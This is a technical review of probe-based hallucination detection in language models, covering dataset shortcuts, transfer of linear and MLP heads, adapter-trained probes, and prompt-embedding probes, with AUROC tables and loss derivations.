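Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from how researchers build their datasets. They tested detectors on six datasets with up to 12 language models. In their versions of four datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A detector can then compare the two texts without using any sign of the model's uncertainty.

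One text-only baseline uses only the similarity between the words of the hallucinated answer and those of the reference answer. Its AUROC is 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

This baseline uses the reference answer, which a real detector wouldn't have, so it isn't text-only in the usual sense. Comparing a probe with it is fair when the prompt also contains the reference, because the language model can then check the answer against the reference too. It is a poor guide for datasets where each input contains only a question and one answer. For those, a classifier trained on the answers' wording would be a better baseline.

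Their more direct evidence comes from their own probe, DRIFT, which averages the hidden states over the answer at four upper layers, takes the differences between layers, and applies logistic regression. On HaluEval, its AUROC was 0.96 on the supplied answers and 0.62 on answers the language model wrote itself, a loss of about three quarters of its above-chance score. Some of that loss may have another cause, because a model's own mistakes could be harder to detect than planted errors. Either way, the score on supplied answers was a very poor predictor of the probe's performance in use.

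Even when a dataset contains a shortcut, some detectors may not use it. On HaluEval, 15 of the 22 methods scored below 0.6. One of these, a version of SAPLMA that replaces the original network with logistic regression on the last token, scored 0.54. Another logistic regression, on hidden states averaged over the whole answer, scored 0.95. The two probes differ in the tokens and the number of layers they read, but both are linear, so the type of classifier can't explain the gap.

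*PARALLAX* is less convincing on RAGTruth, where its low scores probably reflect a shortage of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark and say all their methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, though their results table also lists scores of 0.78 and 0.39. They used 500 answers, 400 of them for training, while DRIFT has 49,164 inputs on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Rathmayr and colleagues trained linear probes on 15,090 RAGTruth answers and reached about 0.89. Some of that score may come from recognising the task, but Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probes also beat chance within each task.

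The paper also reports two different AUROCs for DRIFT on MedHallu, 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in the table of verification checks. The fall on HaluEval is large enough to be believable despite these inconsistencies, but the paper's small differences between methods deserve little weight.

### Does the larger head lose more on new data?

If a large head's advantage comes from memorised entities or shortcuts, that advantage should shrink on data from another source. Dubanowska and colleagues trained heads on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages. They also trained heads on one RAGTruth task at a time and tested them on the others. The table gives AUROC for Llama 2 7B, with averages in the bottom row.

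| Change of data | Linear: same data | Linear: new data | MLP: same data | MLP: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth to SQuAD | 0.795 | 0.514 | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| One RAGTruth task to another | 0.576 | 0.515 | 0.561 | 0.552 |

The MLP's score drops less in both rows, but the differences are small, and the MLP started with a lower score, so it had less room to drop. Neither head is useful on the new data.

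Other comparisons of MLP and linear probes conflict. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, the MLP transferred clearly worse than the linear probe, while Bhandari and colleagues' MLPs usually still outperformed linear heads on new datasets. Extra capacity evidently doesn't have one consistent effect on transfer, which probably depends more on whether a head can fit the training data using spurious cues.

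A probe can also do worse on new data for reasons other than memorising. The meaning of the label may change. For example, human annotators marked RAGTruth answers that the documents didn't support, while a language model marked SQuAD answers by comparing them with a reference. The hidden states may also contain less information about errors in the new data.

Retraining the same head on the new data helps to separate these explanations. A linear probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.686 there, compared with 0.514 for the one trained on RAGTruth. The hidden states therefore contained some information about the SQuAD errors that a linear probe could use, but the probe trained on RAGTruth missed nearly all of it.

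Haller and colleagues altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation and translation, then trained and tested new probes on each altered version. Their results therefore concern what the hidden states contain, and don't show whether a probe trained on the original statements works on altered ones.

Most changes made true and false statements harder to separate, especially when the language model assigned the changed text a lower probability. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the slope relating AUROC to average perplexity was −0.43 for the linear head. The paper gives both −0.43 and −0.46 for the MLP. The MLP's extra layers did not slow the decline, so the lost information had not simply moved into a nonlinear form that this MLP could read.

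Negation, by contrast, had no noticeable effect on either head when Haller and colleagues retrained them. Yet Levinstein and Herrmann had found, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2025), that SAPLMA failed on negated versions of its training statements. Together, the results suggest that the hidden states still separated true from false, but the trained head had learned a rule that worked only on statements without "not".

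### Different directions for different tasks

Studies of linear probes disagree about whether there is a general direction for truth. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that probes trained on simple statements could transfer to logical variations and to question answering, and that more capable models had more consistent truth directions. But Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that linear classifiers for different tasks had little in common. When they restricted each classifier to a few components of the hidden state, the classifiers used almost entirely different ones.

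Perpendicular classifiers are weaker evidence of separate truth directions than they appear. In the earlier two-number example, the topic's obscurity shifted both numbers in the same direction, and LDA's weights were proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. If obscurity instead raises one number and lowers the other in a second dataset, LDA's weights become proportional to $(1, 0.8)$, even though the effect of a hallucination is still $(1, 0)$.

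The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is only 0.22. On the first dataset, a probe trained on the second scores 0.66, while a probe trained on the first scores 0.88. The poor transfer comes entirely from the noise. The difference of means scores 0.76 on both datasets.

Real probes also show this gap between weights and means. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, training on different questions from the same task barely changed the difference of means. The probe's weights changed more and pointed well away from that difference. Comparing mean-shift directions is therefore more informative than comparing weights. Lee and colleagues' mean-shift directions also differed greatly between datasets, so noise in the weights can't be the whole explanation.

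Adding labels from the new dataset helped only partly. With 500 of these labels, Lee and colleagues' linear probe on Mistral averaged 0.703 across the six pairs of datasets, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

In *PARALLAX*, probes trained on MedHallu, the legal questions and RAGTruth scored 0.327, 0.346 and 0.307, respectively, on HaluBench, another question-answering dataset. Scores this far below chance suggest that the probes learned a shortcut whose link to hallucination reverses between datasets.

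The shuffled-label control can also be run on new data. The reasoning probes beat chance in 587 of 600 transfers between tasks for each model, with an average AUROC of 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen. Probes trained on labels shuffled within each position averaged 0.518 and 0.507 in the same transfers, so position in the reasoning explains almost none of what carried over. A hallucination study could train probes on labels shuffled within each type of entity, to check whether a probe that works on a new dataset has only learned that citations are often wrong.

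## Probes trained jointly with low-rank adapters

Most of the evidence on adapter probes comes from Obeso and colleagues, who trained linear heads with and without adapters on five language models. The adapters improved detection on long answers for all five models. Adapters also change the text a model generates, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama's answers were noticeably worse without a penalty on such changes.

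### How the head and the adapters learn together

The adapters go into every layer below the head. Obeso and colleagues don't state the adapters' rank, so the 39 million parameters calculated earlier for rank 16 are only an illustration. The layers above the head have no adapters, but they receive altered hidden states, so the model's predictions of the next word change too.

The training answers came mostly from two sets of prompts. LongFact has 2,280 questions that call for long factual answers. LongFact++, which the researchers wrote, is about ten times larger and includes biographies, landmark court cases and requests for academic references. The full training set had about 25,000 answers, made up of answers from all five models plus 3,000 short answers to TriviaQA questions. The researchers trained both Llama probes on the whole set, including the other models' answers. They trained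 the probes for Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B on only 2,000 answers each, all from the model being probed.

The gradients show why the probe loss moves from every token to the highest-scoring token of each entity. For binary cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to a token's score before the sigmoid is $p - y$. In the earlier example "born in 2002", where the year is wrong, the tokens score 0.05, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.85. Under the token-by-token loss, "born" gets a gradient of −0.95 and the final "02" only −0.15, so training pushes much harder on "born", which contains no error, than on part of the wrong year.

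The hidden state at "born" can't reflect the year either, because a language model processes text from left to right. To raise the score there, the adapters would have to predict the error in advance, perhaps from how obscure the person is. The later form of the loss gives "02" the same −0.15 and the other three tokens zero. However, this form would work poorly at the start of training, because an untrained head's highest-scoring token is more or less random.

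For adapter probes, the full loss has a second part:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, discourages changes to the model's output, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Obeso and colleagues tried two versions. If $\pi_\theta$ is the next-token distribution with adapters and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original one, they are

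$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid q, t_{<i}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, t_{<i})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid q, t_{<i})\big)$$

where $q$ is the question and $t_1, \dots, t_T$ are the tokens of the answer. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, which is low when the adapted model gives high probability to the words in the training answers. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ compares the two distributions directly, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$, and is zero only if they are identical.

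Suppose the original model gives one word a probability of 70% and another 30%. If the adapters change these to 48% and 52%, the divergence is about 0.105. If they change them to 65.5% and 34.5%, the divergence is about 0.005.

The next-token loss is a less direct way to preserve the output, and the training answers make it less effective. The researchers sampled them at a temperature of 0.1, where a model almost always picks its most likely word. If two words had probabilities of 70% and 30%, the more likely one would appear more than 99.9% of the time. Training on such text pushes the 70% towards 100%, which changes the output that the loss is meant to preserve. For the two Llama models, the text also includes answers by other models, which the adapted model may learn to imitate.

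### The gain over a linear head

The table compares the two kinds of probe, with recall measured at a 10% false positive rate. The adapter probes used the next-token penalty at its default weight of 0.01.

| Test data | Model | AUROC: linear | AUROC: adapter | Recall: linear | Recall: adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama 8B | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.588 | 0.680 |
| | Llama 70B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.645 | 0.723 |
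| | Gemma 9B | 0.820 | 0.873 | 0.536 | 0.621 |
| | Qwen 7B | 0.838 | 0.895 | 0.543 | 0.665 |
| | Mistral 24B | 0.848 | 0.889 | 0.575 | 0.676 |
| HealthBench | Llama 8B | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.584 | 0.680 |
| | Llama 70B | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.648 | 0.712 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 8B | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.765 | 0.906 |
| | Llama 70B | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| MATH | Llama 8B | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.574 | 0.691 |
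| | Llama 70B | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.688 | 0.648 |

On LongFact, the adapters add 0.04 to 0.06 to AUROC and 8 to 12 points to recall. The gain is at least as large for the three models with only 2,000 training answers, so the adapters don't need the full training set to improve detection. On LongFact++, each head performed about equally well across dates, people, organisations and other entity types, so the gain is unlikely to come from just one type.

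HealthBench is the most useful test because none of its medical questions were in the training data, so memorised names should help less. The adapters' lead is still the same size as on LongFact for the smaller Llama and only slightly smaller for the larger one. The test is not entirely independent, since the training prompts include medical topics and the same automatic checker labelled both datasets.

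The TriviaQA scores are high partly because of how Obeso and colleagues chose the questions. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that a model got right every time or wrong every time, which leaves out the uncertain cases. On the smaller Llama, the entropy of the next-token distribution, which needs no training, has an AUROC of 0.938 on these questions. It beats the linear probe, and only the adapter probe does better.

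On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a probe's score for a solution is the highest score it gives any token in it. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, AUROC rises by 0.011 while recall falls by 4 points. Chance could explain the drop in recall, since the test has only 500 problems. Even if the model got half of them wrong, each recall figure would have a standard error of about 3 points.

### What the adapters do to the model's writing

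Obeso and colleagues measured the side effects on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answer to the original's, so 50% means no change in quality. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The last column gives AUROC on LongFact.

| Configuration | KL divergence | Win rate (%) | MMLU (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
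| Linear head, no adapters | 0 | 50.0 | 70.9 | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9 | 63.4 | 0.894 |
| Next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4 | 67.4 | 0.894 |
| Next-token penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2 | 72.1 | 0.888 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5 | 67.6 | 0.894 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8 | 71.2 | 0.890 |

When the adapter was trained without a penalty, GPT-4.1 rated the adapted model's answer as better only 35.9% of the time, and MMLU accuracy dropped by 7.5 points. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.5 prevented nearly all of this damage and kept 90% of the gain in AUROC. Most of the improvement in detection therefore doesn't require changing what the model writes.

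The main results come from probes trained with the weak next-token penalty, for which the win rate was 34.4%. Keeping both the published detection scores and the original quality of writing would require the stronger KL penalty. On LongFact, this lowers AUROC by only 0.004 for the smaller Llama, but Obeso and colleagues don't report the difference for the larger model or the other datasets.

A win rate of 52.8% doesn't show that the adapters improved the model. With the KL weight at 0.9999, training should leave the model almost unchanged, yet its win rate was 46.3%, with a 90% confidence interval of 44.3% to 48.8%. The intervals reflect only the choice of comparisons, not other sources of variation such as differences between training runs.

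When the researchers put the head on the final layer and used the weak penalty, the adapted models sometimes wrote more cautiously, which may be welcome. Asked about collagen for knee arthritis, the original 8-billion-parameter Llama listed several studies with full references. The adapted model also cited studies, but wrote in its reference list that it couldn't find them. The examples are hand-picked, and the effect appeared only with the head on the final layer.

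### One pass or two

Adapters can run while the model generates its answer, or in a separate pass over text that the original model has already generated. Running them during generation adds little computation and lets a system stop in the middle of an answer. A separate pass leaves the original model's output unchanged, so training needs no penalty for altering it, but nearly every token goes through the network twice. This second pass is faster than generating the answer because it can process many tokens at once, but it takes nearly as much total computation.

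Judging by the LongFact results, removing the penalty raises AUROC by only 0.004, too little to justify a second pass. A second pass also changes the baseline for the adapter probe. A linear probe on the generating model adds almost no compute, whereas the compute for another pass could instead run a different detector, such as the separate observer model that Rathmayr and colleagues used to check finished answers. Adapter probes also work on other models' answers, so the monitor could be smaller than the model that generated the answers.

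The published AUROCs describe the two-pass arrangement more closely, because Obeso and colleagues tested each probe on text from the original model. When adapters run during generation, the probe scores text that the adapted model wrote. Even with the strong KL penalty, a divergence of 0.0046 per token adds up to about 2.3 over 500 tokens, so a typical answer from the adapted model is roughly ten times as likely under that model as under the original. The adapted model's answers will therefore differ from the original's, though they may be just as good.

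The evaluation also relies on the checker to mark the entities in advance, and the 10% false positive rate applies only to those entities. In live use, the entities are unmarked, so the probe can also raise false alarms on the words between them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses one probe to find entities and another to classify them in a system it trained on Gemma's answers to LongFact++ prompts. The model then writes a correction or retraction for any entity that the classifier flags.

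Obeso and colleagues ran one test in which a probe trained with the strong KL penalty monitored the model as it generated text. Whenever any token scored above 0.5, they stopped the model and substituted "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama attempted 76 of every 100 questions without monitoring and got about 21 right and 55 wrong. With monitoring, it attempted 19 and got about half of them right. The probe stopped 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones, which the researchers consider impractical for real use.

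### Other possible reasons for the gain

The comparison doesn't include an MLP head, so a small network on the original hidden states might achieve some of the adapters' gain. The MLP in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* had slightly higher recall than the adapter probe on Qwen's LongFact answers, but the figures aren't comparable because that study scored individual tokens.

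The choice of layer may favour the adapters. Both heads read a layer near the top (layer 30 of 32 in the smaller Llama), although many studies of frozen models get their best results near the middle. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained MLP probes at several depths of the same instruction-tuned Llama. They scored the probes by prediction-rejection ratio, which reflects how much the remaining answers improve as those with the lowest confidence are discarded. A score of 0 is equivalent to discarding answers at random, and 1 to discarding them in the best possible order. Probes on the middle layer scored 0.64, and those on layer 28 and the last layer scored 0.59.

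A linear head at layer 30 of a frozen model can't use information that the model has at layer 16 but later discards or rearranges. Adapters can preserve that information until layer 30. Some of their gain might therefore disappear if the linear head were trained at its best layer, which would be easy to test.

Obeso and colleagues don't report a control task or a test on answers that share no entities with the training answers. They kept the test prompts out of the training data, but the same names can still appear in both sets of answers. For part of LongFact++, a language model wrote 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, so the same people and papers are likely to appear in many answers. The HealthBench result suggests that memorised names don't explain most of the gain, but it doesn't show how much they contribute to the LongFact scores.

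TriviaQA has a similar problem. The researchers separated training and test questions within each model's data, then pooled the training data across models. A question in the smaller Llama's test set may therefore also have been in the training set, paired with the larger Llama's answer. The overlap is probably small, because TriviaQA has tens of thousands of questions and the larger Llama contributed only 1,000 training answers. The datasets are public, so other researchers could measure the overlap and run the coin-toss control from the previous section.

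### Fitting the checker's mistakes

A flexible head can also fit mistakes in the labels. The checker's missed errors and false flags affect the probes differently. In the test with planted errors, the checker correctly judged all 729 that it identified as entities, and missed the other 175 because it did not identify them.

If the checker misses an error, training treats the error as background text, with a tenth of the weight of an entity, and ignores it once the loss depends only on the highest-scoring tokens. The test also leaves it out, because it scores only the entities that the checker marked. But correct entities that the checker wrongly flags have full weight in training and count as hallucinations in the test.

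False flags can put a ceiling on the score of a detector that knows only the truth. Suppose 30% of the marked entities are really hallucinated. Out of 1,000, the checker would flag those 300 and also 111 of the 700 correct ones, going by its false-flag rate of 15.8% in the planted-error test. A perfect detector of truth would score the 300 above everything else, but it couldn't tell the 111 from the 589 correct entities that the checker passed. Its AUROC would be

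$$\frac{300}{411} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{111}{411} = 0.865$$

The linear probe on the smaller Llama scores 0.854, just under this ceiling, and the adapter probe scores 0.894. A probe can exceed the ceiling only by predicting which correct entities the checker will flag. If half of the entities were hallucinated, the ceiling would be 0.93 and neither probe would reach it. Obeso and colleagues note that the Wikipedia facts they used for the planted-error test are probably easier to verify than ordinary model output. So the real rate of false flags may be higher, and the ceiling lower.

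The checker's mistakes may well be predictable. It is instructed to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims and to answer "Insufficient Information" when it can't confirm them, and that label also counts as a hallucination. It should therefore wrongly flag true but obscure facts more often than other true facts. A probe can learn to recognise obscurity, and a probe trained with adapters may learn this better than a linear head on a frozen model because the adapters can combine information from the whole answer so far.

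To partly test whether the probes had learned Claude 4 Sonnet's labelling quirks, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabelled 224 of the answers Sonnet had labelled. Probes that had learned those quirks should score lower on the new labels, but AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for the smaller Llama and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the larger one. The test would miss mistakes that both Claude models make. More human labels would help, since only 50 entities have them so far. At about $0.70 per long answer, automatically labelling the 22,000 long training answers would cost about $15,000, while training an adapter probe for the smaller Llama takes less than two hours on one GPU.

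### Tests and successors in 2026

Stacey and colleagues tested the released adapter probe for the smaller Llama on six datasets, treating each answer as a single entity. They compared it with middle-layer versions of SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's MLP. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio, averaged separately over the three datasets of short answers and the three of longer ones (two of news summaries and one of medical answers).

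| Detector | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, trained on the same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, trained on nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| SAPLMA, trained on several datasets from another task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Adapter probe | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Probability the model gives its own answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On the longer answers, the adapter probe performs at chance. This is partly because the measure of correctness compares each answer with a reference text rather than checking its facts. When a language model judged correctness instead, the score of the SAPLMA probe trained on nine other datasets rose from 0.03 to 0.14. Stacey and colleagues don't report that comparison for the adapter probe.

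The results on short answers are harder to explain. On TriviaQA, which was part of its training data, the adapter probe scored 0.37, against 0.69 for the model's own probability. Obeso and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.965 on the same dataset. Some of the gap must arise because they removed uncertain questions. The new test also apparently used answers from the base version of Llama, while the adapters had been fitted to the instruction-tuned version. Even so, a score this low shows that the original result depends heavily on how Obeso and colleagues built their test.

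Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, took the method further for models that answer from supplied documents. Their adapters have rank 32, and the head is a three-layer MLP at the middle of the model. The training loss is the sum of the next-token loss and the detection loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

The questions concern facts dated after May 23, 2024, which the models used to build the dataset could not have learned in training. Half of the prompts leave out the passage that contains the answer. A model has to find the answer in the documents, or decline if it is missing.

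Unlike the earlier work, their experiments include ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, with no detection loss, as a control. At Llama 2 7B's middle layer, joint training raised the AUROC for detecting hallucinated tokens from 0.789 to 0.896, while ordinary fine-tuning didn't improve it. The gain therefore comes from the detection labels rather than from further training on the task alone. On Qwen3 4B, dropping the language-modelling loss raised AUROC from 0.927 to 0.931, so preserving the model's ability to write lowered AUROC by only about 0.004. The experiments vary the layer but not the architecture of the probe head, so they don't show whether an MLP head improves detection once adapters are in place.

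Ridder and colleagues wanted the model's output to change. Llama 2's hallucination rate fell from 57% to 13% of answers, and its refusals rose from 23% to 45% of prompts, close to the ideal of 50%. Qwen3 4B's hallucination rate, already low at 5.6% of answers, fell to 3.6%. A penalty that keeps the output close to the original would have worked against these improvements.

They also tested the adapter probe that Obeso and colleagues had trained with a KL penalty. Its AUROC for individual tokens was only 0.70 on RAGTruth's questions and on their own data, where the label depends on the supplied documents. It did better on whole answers, beating every other detector on HaluEval (0.949) and on PopQA questions without documents (0.723). When a document contradicted what the model had learned in training, the probe's AUROC was 0.851, compared with 0.974 when the two agreed. The probe may have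 learned to judge statements against general knowledge, which would explain why it has trouble when the documents are supposed to take priority.

Neither group tested the linear probe from the same release, so the low scores on new data could have come from either the adapters or the training labels. If the labels were the cause, a linear probe trained on them would have done just as badly on new data.

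## What the adapter learns: reading the model or training a new judge

Training an adapter on the labels changes the model's hidden states, so a higher score doesn't show where the extra information came from. For example, an adapter probe that flags "1715" in the false sentence "The Treaty of Utrecht dates from 1715" (the year was 1713) could be doing any of three things.

The adapters could be reading out an error signal that the frozen model already had. A middle layer may encode this signal in a form that a linear probe on a late layer can't use, and the adapters may then carry it to the probe head.

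The adapters could be making a comparison that the frozen model doesn't make. The frozen model may store the year 1713 in its weights and produce it when someone asks for the date, yet not compare it with the year in the sentence during ordinary processing. The adapters could learn to retrieve the stored year and check the text against it.

Or the probe could be using surface cues. If the training labels mark most exact years in sentences about old treaties as wrong, the adapters can learn that pattern, and the probe would then give "1713" the same high score.

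An adapter could do all of these at once. Readout and comparison also overlap, since a model may do part of a comparison without the adapter. But both depend on what the model learned before it was trained on any hallucination labels, while using surface cues doesn't, so the accounts predict different results.

| Test | Readout | Comparison | Surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the year and leave the rest alone | Score falls | Score falls | Score stays high |
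| Facts the detecting model doesn't know | Gain only if the states mark them as unfamiliar | Little gain | Same gain as for other facts |
| Labels needed | Few | Probably more | Few for a simple cue |
| Text classifier with little stored knowledge | Does worse | Does worse | Does as well |

Research on fine-tuning makes it plausible that the adapter reads information the model already has. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities and usually added a thin "wrapper" to them. But the tasks were artificial, and a thin wrapper could also detect surface cues.

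### Detecting errors in other models' text

Obeso and colleagues trained an adapter probe for each of their five models on that model's own answers, then ran it on answers from the other four. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own answers. They infer that the probes mostly capture signs of factuality that don't depend on the model.

This counts against one version of readout, in which the probe detects uncertainty found only in the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. When Mistral processes an answer by Llama, it has no access to Llama's hidden states. But a probe that relied on surface cues in the text would transfer just as easily. All five models answered the same test prompts, and the same checker labelled the answers.

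The drop of 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC could also cancel much of the adapters' benefit, since on LongFact they had added only 0.04 to 0.06 to the AUROC of a linear head. Obeso and colleagues don't report the same test for linear probes, which might lose just as much or hardly anything.

Two results fit the comparison account better. Probes on larger models did better on every model's answers, and every probe did better on answers from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that large models' answers include correct facts that a small detector hasn't learned and therefore can't distinguish from errors. They also note a confound, since the same adapter settings give a larger model more trainable parameters.

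In another experiment, they had the model write a long answer, then quoted one sentence from it and asked the model whether that sentence contained a hallucination. AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for short TriviaQA answers. They then trained LoRA adapters to answer "Yes" or "No" correctly, but this improved the scores only marginally.

This is hard to explain by either comparison or surface cues. The yes-or-no training used labels from the same checker, so if adapters easily learned either skill from those labels, the model's answers should have improved a lot. Readout explains it better, because the error signal may sit at the tokens of the wrong name or date, where the probe head reads it directly. To answer yes or no, the model has to collect that signal from earlier in the conversation.

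The two kinds of training differ in other ways, though, since the probe gets a label for every token and the yes-or-no model gets one per sentence. Obeso and colleagues also chose the wording of the question before fine-tuning and think a different setup might work better. An earlier study had trained adapters to judge text with some success, so this result doesn't show that they can't learn to do it.

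### Frozen probes and adapters in 2024

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared three detectors on six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The first was a small neural network on the frozen model's last layer. The second used the same network but added rank-8 adapters to the model. The third had adapters but no separate network, and learned to choose between two tokens that stood for "no" and "yes". All three trained on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets.

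The frozen probe beat simple baselines on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the models wrote their own answers to the same questions, good results required adapters, and the yes-or-no version did best. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the baselines, and adding more helped less after about 5,000.

Kapoor and colleagues' experiment includes a nonlinear head on a frozen model, which Obeso and colleagues' work lacked. Because this frozen probe was already nonlinear, the adapters' gain can't come from nonlinearity in the head. The choice of layer may still explain part of the gain, because the last layer is often a poor place for a frozen probe.

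Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether the adapters had merely learned which questions the model tends to get wrong. They kept the questions and the labels but replaced the model's answers with incorrect ones, so only the question could help predict the label. The detector trained on this data did about as well as the frozen probe but much worse than the detector trained on the real answers.

So question difficulty could account for all of the frozen probe's score but not all of the adapters'. Classifiers on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which contain nothing specific to Llama or Mistral, also matched the frozen probe. The adapters' gain over the frozen probe did depend on the answers. It might have come from checking them against stored knowledge, but replacing the answers also removed any surface cues, such as vague wording, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

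Results on other models' answers again suggest that the adapter learns to compare an answer with what the model knows, rather than to read the model's private uncertainty. Mistral 7B detected Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did itself. A stronger model with more stored knowledge would have this advantage, though it might also be better at picking up cues.

The adapters transferred well between formats. When Kapoor and colleagues trained the yes-or-no detector on multiple-choice questions and tested it on written answers, it beat even a frozen probe trained on written answers. On programming problems, which the training data didn't include, it reached an AUROC of 0.80 for Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.57 for the same model without training. Only 3.2% of that model's programs were correct, so much of the gain could come from recognising the few easy problems.

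### A few trained vectors at the input

A detector can also alter the hidden states without changing any weights. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh insert $M$ trained vectors among the embeddings of the input tokens. The frozen model processes these vectors like ordinary words, and a linear head reads one hidden state further up. With hidden states of $d$ numbers, the number of trained parameters is

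$$M d + d + 1$$

For Qwen3-32B, $d$ is 5,120, so five vectors have 25,600 parameters, and the head brings the total to 30,721. The vectors usually worked best at the beginning of the input, where every later token can attend to them. In the configurations where placing vectors only at the beginning worked best, the median number of vectors was five.

The table gives AUROC for whole answers. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems and MedQA of multiple-choice medical questions.

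| Model | TriviaQA: linear | PEP | GSM8K: linear | PEP | MedQA: linear | PEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.766 | 0.793 | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.514 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.776 | 0.839 | 0.700 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.755 | 0.868 | 0.704 | 0.783 | 0.737 | 0.838 |

PEP does clearly better in eight of the nine cases, all except the smallest model on MedQA, where neither probe is much better than guessing. It gains 0.113 for Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, whereas in Aiersilan's matched tests, a nonlinear head with roughly a million extra parameters on top of a frozen model added at most 0.01. Adding about 25,000 parameters at the input thus seems to have helped more than adding a million at the output, but the datasets differ, and many of Aiersilan's linear scores left little room for improvement.

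The linear baseline in the PEP experiments may also be weak. Mrykhin and Malykh chose its layer on validation data but kept the regularisation at scikit-learn's default, $C = 1$. They had 10,000 training answers for TriviaQA. By Cover's count, a linear probe on the larger model's 5,120 numbers can fit about 99% of all possible labellings of that many points, while one on Qwen3-0.6B's 1,024 can fit almost none. The larger model's baseline therefore has much more room to overfit.

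The scores are consistent with the linear probe overfitting. On TriviaQA, it gets slightly worse as the model grows, while PEP's lead over it rises from 0.027 to 0.094 and then 0.113. Rathmayr and colleagues' linear probes also did worse on larger Qwen models until they limited the probes' capacity. PEP's true advantage over a well-tuned linear probe could therefore be much smaller than 0.113.

Any remaining advantage could come from reading information the model already has. The model's weights stay fixed, so the vectors can only steer computations it already performs. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from fine-tuning, so training very few parameters can bring out a good deal of existing ability.

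A small parameter count doesn't rule out learning from the labels, though. Ten thousand yes-or-no labels contain at most 10,000 bits, and PEP has more parameters than that. Like PEP, the trained prefix that Li and colleagues put in front of GPT-2 worked only through the input, and it learned random word tags with 74% accuracy.

PEP also worked when it read the model's state before the model had written an answer. In eight of nine cases, it beat the linear probe that had access to the finished answer. PEP can't have done this by comparing the answer with something else, because there was no answer yet. The state may encode that the model lacks the answer, or the probe may have learned which questions are hard. The weak baseline may also explain part of PEP's advantage here.

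The results on other models' answers resemble those of Obeso and colleagues. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but the best detector for a given model's answers was usually the one built on the largest model, Qwen3-32B. Extra adapter capacity is a less likely explanation for this than it was for LoRA, because PEP has very few parameters at any model size.

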